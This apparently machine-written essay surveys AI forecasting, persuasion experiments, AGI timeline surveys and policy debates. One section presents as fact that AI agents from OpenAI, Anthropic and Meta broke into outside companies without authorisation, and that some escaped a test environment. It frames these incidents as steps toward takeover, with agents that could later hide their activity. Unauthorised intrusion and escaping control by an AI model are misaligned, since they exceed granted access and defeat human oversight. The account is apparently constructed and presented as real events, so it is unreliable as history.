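In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that people can stay in control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and that controlling AI will take up a growing share of people's work. Ordinary engineering already offers some methods, such as giving a system only the access its task requires, recording what it does and keeping a separate way to shut it down. They also expect companies to want control, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes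 to be worth using. But a company afraid of falling behind a rival might tolerate the mistakes.

### Forecasting political events

The essay also contains two testable predictions about skills that would help an AI gain power. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, because they think trained people are already close to the limit that chance sets on political forecasting. They were more confident about teams of people, especially teams with simple automated tools. They also predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

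Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting tournaments, said in February 2026 that professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems also came second and fifth in a field of hundreds, while people came third and fourth.

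The Cup is a small test. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, each season has about fifty questions, such as who will win an election in Nepal. Suppose fifty independent events each have a 70% chance of happening, and the scoring penalises the squared distance between forecast and outcome. In about 22% of such tournaments, a forecaster who always says 60% will beat a rival who always gives the correct 70%. Metaculus ran a contest between bots and professionals last spring with 297 questions, and with that many questions the figure falls to about 3%. Metaculus found that the professionals still led narrowly in that contest.

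The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July that the best AI agents had probably matched superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) explains that this means the two were statistically indistinguishable on the institute's benchmark. Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* points out that the comparison is imperfect because the institute last surveyed its human panel in 2024, on different questions.

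All of this is consistent with the prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it. AI has drawn level with people but hasn't meaningfully outperformed them, and the Cup's questions covered much more than geopolitics. If people are already near the limit set by chance, Narayanan and Kapoor should expect a tie, because AI would catch up but couldn't get far ahead. If AI takes a clear lead in the next year or two, the limit must be higher than they thought.

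AI might well take that lead by doing more research. In the same *Telling the Future* post, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen writes that an AI can do research in half an hour that would take a person a week. For one question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. A human team could copy such an agent's answers, so the prediction can fail only if the phrase "simple automated tools" excludes AI forecasters.

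An AI trying to steer events would need to know what each possible action would cause. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how one event would change the chance of another. Experts who spoke to Scott Alexander for *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Astral Codex Ten, November 2026) thought AI still trailed the best superforecasters on these questions.

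### Persuading people to change their minds

AI's lead in persuasion is much clearer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position on a 100-point scale, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. The table gives the change in agreement compared with people who chatted about a non-political topic.

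| Human persuaders | Number | Points they shifted agreement | Extra points AI shifted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of them about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place, but the AI still beat those 43 by about four points.

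The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. It averaged 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, and false claims seemed to work about as well as true ones.

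The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After the conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by 21p, while canvassers from a firm that had fundraised for the charity for seven years raised it by 7p.

These results are strong evidence that skilled people are far from the limit of persuasion by text. They don't directly test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because changing your mind about a policy isn't acting against your own interest, and for most people neither is giving a few pence to charity. A closer test would compare AI with practised fraudsters at talking people out of their savings, but no ethics committee would approve it. The human persuaders might also have done better if the researchers hadn't disabled copying and pasting, which stopped them from using prepared text to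 make up for slow typing.

The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. They found no lasting effect of either on donations. One conversation therefore gives an AI little lasting influence. An AI that people talk to every day might have much more, but the experiments didn't test repeated persuasion.

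### What the 2026 break-ins show

Over the summer, several companies disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside computer systems without authorisation. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic's hacked four companies and Meta's hacked one. The agents' ability gained them this access, which is a step towards power. But access to a system isn't lasting control of it, and people could still shut the agents down.

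In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, a September essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan describe two opposing interpretations of these incidents. Security specialists mostly blame the companies for skipping basic precautions and don't think the break-ins show a new level of hacking ability. AI safety researchers mostly see a failure of alignment and expect such incidents to do more damage as agents become more capable and learn to reason covertly.

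Ajeya Cotra of METR, who helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Nobody has a way to measure that distance, and the remaining steps, such as surviving discovery, could be far harder than the ones the agents took. She argues more persuasively that later groups of agents could hide their activity better, so people might not get another warning this clear in time.

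Both interpretations can be right, because poor alignment explains why the agents tried to get out and poor security explains how they managed it. Kapoor and Narayanan say that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but also that controlling AI agents is not a solved problem. They are cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace with ability if companies and governments invest enough in research, turn existing methods into usable tools and make sure companies adopt them. In 2025 they had written that control didn't require technical breakthroughs. They may still think so, but their optimism now depends on investment that companies might not make.

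If security was the main problem, break-ins should become rare at companies that adopt the known methods. If break-ins continue there, control is hard. Counting disclosures won't show which is true, because companies may also be looking harder for break-ins than they did before July.

### Resilience or a slower frontier

Kapoor and Narayanan's main policy is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, they recommend screening orders for synthetic biology materials and using AI to find security flaws in places such as schools, hospitals and power grids. They accept that slow adoption offers no protection against misuse, since an attacker can do harm without reorganising an institution. They also want governments to make reducing uncertainty about AI's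 risks a goal in its own right, by gathering better evidence.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, also from September, reflects concern that safety work isn't keeping up with AI's abilities. The news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) that he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first proposal. A coordinated slowdown might also help the companies already in the lead, including his own.

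If AI is a normal technology, heavy restrictions could make it more dangerous. Nuclear inspectors can watch for enriched uranium, but AI has no comparable bottleneck, and Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that openly available models are only months behind the best ones. Governments trying to keep dangerous abilities out of reach would have to license models, restrict open ones and tighten the rules with each advance. In his World Bank slides, Narayanan warns that this would concentrate power in companies and governments and make the shock more sudden when the restrictions failed. He and Kapoor also point to the US government's attempts to restrict encryption software, which courts and officials eventually reversed. Encryption became the basis of online banking.

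If superintelligence is close, relying on resilience looks reckless. Resilience requires new laws, funding and cooperation between many agencies, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is bad at all this. A hospital that takes three years to replace its software has little protection against attackers whose tools improve every few months. Resilience also depends on people's ability to recover from a disaster and correct their mistakes, which they couldn't do if they had permanently lost control.

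But many of the arguments against restricting who can use a model don't apply to slowing development, which would leave existing models available and give defenders more time. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give them that time. In their September essay, they use Amodei's phrase and write that standards for how AI companies govern themselves should be a key way to "pace the frontier". They would also make companies liable for what their agents do. They still think that drastic measures designed for superintelligence would do great harm if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

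Both sides support making AI companies more transparent, auditing them independently and protecting outside safety researchers from legal action. Amodei's embedded evaluators would be one way to carry out such audits. In their joint statement, Kapoor et al. also agree that nobody should let AI control critical systems autonomously or improve itself without monitoring. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in May that they had yet to see concrete federal action even on the measures both sides support.

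## What surveys and forecasters say, and how earlier forecasts turned out

How much time governments have to prepare depends on when highly capable AI arrives. Published forecasts range from 2027 to the end of the century, partly because forecasters disagree and partly because they are answering different questions.

### Current forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's answers from spring 2026. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It published its fourth survey in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial site Portfolio. The table also includes Metaculus, using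 its question list as of 26 July, and the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*.

| Who answered | When | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel experts | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 2050 (median, if it happens by 2100) |
| Panel superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same | 2047 (median, if it happens by 2100) |
| 1,580 AI researchers | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 (50% chance) |
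| Same survey | December 2024 | Machines can fully automate every occupation | 2098 (50% chance) |
| About 1,800 Metaculus forecasters | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI": one system passes set tests of language, mathematics and a video game | August 2028 |
| About 1,900 Metaculus forecasters | July 2026 | "General AI": harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
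| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

None of these is a forecast of an intelligence explosion. Most concern AGI or the automation of work, which could arrive without AI repeatedly speeding up its own development. The Superhuman AI Researcher comes closest, but a company could have one and still run into diminishing returns.

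The panel's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. Someone who held all the median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40%, and would reach 50% only in the late 2050s.

Different definitions can't explain the gap between the panel and the AI Futures Project. The panel's definition of AGI requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The AI Futures Project's last milestone is harder, yet the project gives at least a 35% chance of reaching it before 2028, while the panel's figures imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Some of the difference may come from timing, since the panel answered six months before METR reported a doubled pace at Anthropic. The AI Futures Project also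 assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

In response to METR's report, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved his median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027, Zvi reports. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the team's model had given under a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress as much as METR's figures imply. Lifland and colleagues then extended several recent trends and got dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. They say they couldn't reach strong conclusions about why their model had failed. METR's own estimate was also very uncertain.

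Paul Christiano, who in 2018 expected years of visible economic change before any sudden takeoff, now thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, according to Zvi. Zvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks many people changed their forecasts too late, because the companies were already reporting the acceleration. Forecasts that changed because of METR's report don't independently confirm it.

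### How wording moves the date

In two very similarly worded questions, AI Impacts asked when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when the same will be true of every occupation. The table combines Portfolio's figures for 2024 with earlier results from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal paper on the 2023 survey.

| Survey | Every task (50% chance) | Every occupation (50% chance) | Gap in years |
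|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The answers are hard to reconcile. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do all the tasks that make up any occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Laws and customs don't explain the gap, because both questions are about what machines could do, not what people would let them do. AI Impacts' researchers don't know the reason. Perhaps respondents think of writing code when they read "task" and of a surgeon when they read "occupation".

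Someone who expects AI soon can therefore cite 2042, and a sceptic can cite 2098, from the same survey. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that the earlier dates get much more attention. Its reanalysis of the 2023 survey combines both questions and gives a 20% chance by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. The date for occupations also moved 48 years between surveys a year apart, so researchers probably don't hold firm views about it.

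The panel's AGI question asks when most panelists will agree that AGI exists, which could be years after the first system that qualifies. According to a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its first report after a critic objected to how it had handled another question about what panelists would say. A footnote to the institute's 2026 results describes AGI as beating "the top human performance", a higher standard than the 90th percentile in the main text.

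In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published in March 2025, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. That was before AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and 52.4% said AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough. The difference between the two figures doesn't measure a change of opinion, because the questions and the respondents were different.

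Someone can also doubt current methods and still expect AGI soon. In the Cybernews poll, 66% said AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, and 52.4% said it would take a breakthrough. Those figures add up to about 118%, so at least 18% of respondents must have given both answers. Presumably they expect the breakthrough soon.

### Questions about the explosion itself

A small survey that METR ran with the Forecasting Research Institute addresses the disputed question more directly. METR (2025) asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely AI was to make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The specialists' median answer was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

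The forecasters also estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration if AI could beat human researchers at month-long projects. The estimate rose to 18%, which must be the superforecasters' figure, since the specialists had started at 20%. They still thought the acceleration unlikely, so their doubts must be about more than when AI will be able to do research. Perhaps they also expected scarce chips or diminishing returns to limit it.

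METR's estimate for Anthropic makes the 8% look low, because a company that has doubled its old pace is well on the way to tripling it. But that estimate covers one company's progress on easily graded tasks, and the pace would have to hold for two years. There were also only ten superforecasters, so replacing a few of them could have changed the median considerably.

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. People can worry about an unlikely event if it would be bad enough, so this doesn't mean that those twenty expect it soon. The interviewees agreed that recursive improvement was possible but disagreed about when it would happen. Academics were more sceptical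 of explosive growth than people at the leading AI companies.

Cybernews asked about recursive self-improvement by name, defining it as a system that helps create a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with little human involvement. About 26% of respondents said AI could already do this, 21% expected it within two years, 35% expected it to take between three and 25 years, and 3% said it would never happen. METR found in the same month that AI at Anthropic still worked mainly as an assistant. Many of the 26% were probably thinking only of AI that helps create a better version of itself.

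### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have often underestimated AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a four-month tournament with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

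One such miss proves little by itself, because the tournament had 172 questions and about one in 43 events correctly given a 2.3% chance should happen. But other forecasts of AI progress have also been too slow. According to VentureBeat, the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. It took about three, if either of the results from autumn 2026 counts.

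The institute's panel did better on the same subject, but not by much. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Assuming a constant chance each year for 15 years, that is about 6% a year, and it happened in roughly the first year. The panel's spring 2026 forecasts went out of date even faster. Its experts expected the longest 80% time horizon at the end of the year to be 3.4 hours, but METR listed a model at 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

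People who expected rapid progress have a better record on AI abilities. Williams, who is sceptical of an imminent explosion, grants this and says Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario for the years up to 2026 held up surprisingly well. Professional AI forecasters have also been too cautious. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, one of them says that two successive generations of coding models beat his expectations.

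*AI 2027* is an exception, because progress was at first slower than in its scenario. When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published it, they thought 2027 was the most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. At 75%, a fully automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 instead of March 2027.

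The forecasters gave themselves that grade, and it combines very different results. An earlier grading put the overall pace at 65% of the scenario's, and benchmark scores and data centres raised that figure most. AI's speed-up of AI research, which matters most for an intelligence explosion, was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted, Second Thoughts notes. In November the same forecasters calculated from METR's report that this speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. Research may really have accelerated that much within a year, but the measure is also very uncertain, so a forecast that depends on it will change considerably with each new estimate.

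The team's dates have moved both later and earlier. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), published in December, put fully automated coding three to five years later than the team's previous model had. The new model put superintelligence in 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*. Four months later, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon needed for an automated coder from three years to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By November the whole team expected automated research in 2027.

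The team moved its dates back by several years and then forward again within twelve months, so it can't know the date to within a year or two. Still, changing a forecast when evidence changes is good practice, and the team explains its reasons in unusual detail.

Anthropic has predicted that "powerful AI", roughly a system more capable than leading experts in most fields, will arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but argues that the prediction probably won't come true.

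### From benchmarks to society

Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario was much more accurate about AI's abilities than about its social effects. *AI 2027* shows a similar split in its predictions about China. It predicted that the leading Chinese company would be about six months behind the best American models, and the actual gap is about seven. It also predicted that by mid-2026 the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects and prioritize acquiring chips, but Lifland and colleagues know of no sign that this has happened. Their biggest error was in predicting how prominent AI would be in public opinion.

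Revenue complicates this pattern because it depends on what customers decide, yet it had reached 80% of the predicted level at the earlier grading and later overtook the scenario, according to the forecasters' reply on Second Thoughts. Revenue had been growing by a fairly steady multiple each year, so the forecasters could extend that trend. They had no such trend for predicting whether a government would take over an industry. A good record on benchmarks is therefore some reason to trust their forecasts of chips and sales, but very little reason to trust their account of how states and voters will react.

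Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, forecasts AI's ability and its use separately in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He gives a 50% chance that by 2034 AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Once AI reaches that level, he gives a 25% chance that it will be doing half of those jobs in less than three years and a 50% chance in less than ten. His median for use is therefore in the 2040s, which is closer to the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor expect than to the timeline in *AI 2027*.

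### Why informed people stay apart

Discussion alone doesn't close these gaps. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, debating in writing and talking on video calls, and the institute published the results in 2024. At the start, the median worried participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.1%. By the end the figures were 20% and 0.12%.

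Participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The best candidate was an evaluator such as METR finding that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected even that to close only a small part of the gap. The break-ins of summer 2026 came partway to meeting this condition, since OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment, but people could still shut them down.

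The sceptics and the worried group both expected very capable AI this century, and their estimates were much closer when the question covered a wider range of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. The participants attributed much of their disagreement to general views of how the world changes. The sceptics observed that change is usually slow, and wanted strong evidence before expecting anything else. The worried group thought ordinary history would be a poor guide once a more capable kind of mind arrived. The two groups were debating catastrophe, but the same views also lead to different forecasts of an intelligence explosion.

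Experts on the institute's panel give a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will have mattered about as much as electricity, 24% that it will have mattered as much as agriculture, and 11% that it will compare with the rise of humans. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from each person's own uncertainty and not from disagreement between them, so a typical expert is undecided rather than committed to one camp.

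Forecasters also differ in their access to unreleased models. Staff at AI companies can see the next models months before anyone else, and AI Impacts says its survey probably includes too few of these staff. They also tend to own shares in their employers, and many took the job because they already expected AI to be important. Any of these would make them more likely than academics to expect an intelligence explosion, so it is unclear which explains the difference Field and colleagues found between the two groups.

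Outsiders discount what the companies say for the same reason. The Economist, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger, suspected that companies made some of the grandest claims "with at least one eye on marketing". Zvi points out that Anthropic had published a speed-up of at least 1.5 six weeks before METR's report, but many forecasters changed their forecasts only when METR reported something similar. METR's researchers, whom Anthropic didn't pay, also raised their estimate once they saw the company's data, which suggests that access to such data explains at least part of the divide. A better test would be to show the full report to sceptical academics with no stake in any AI company.
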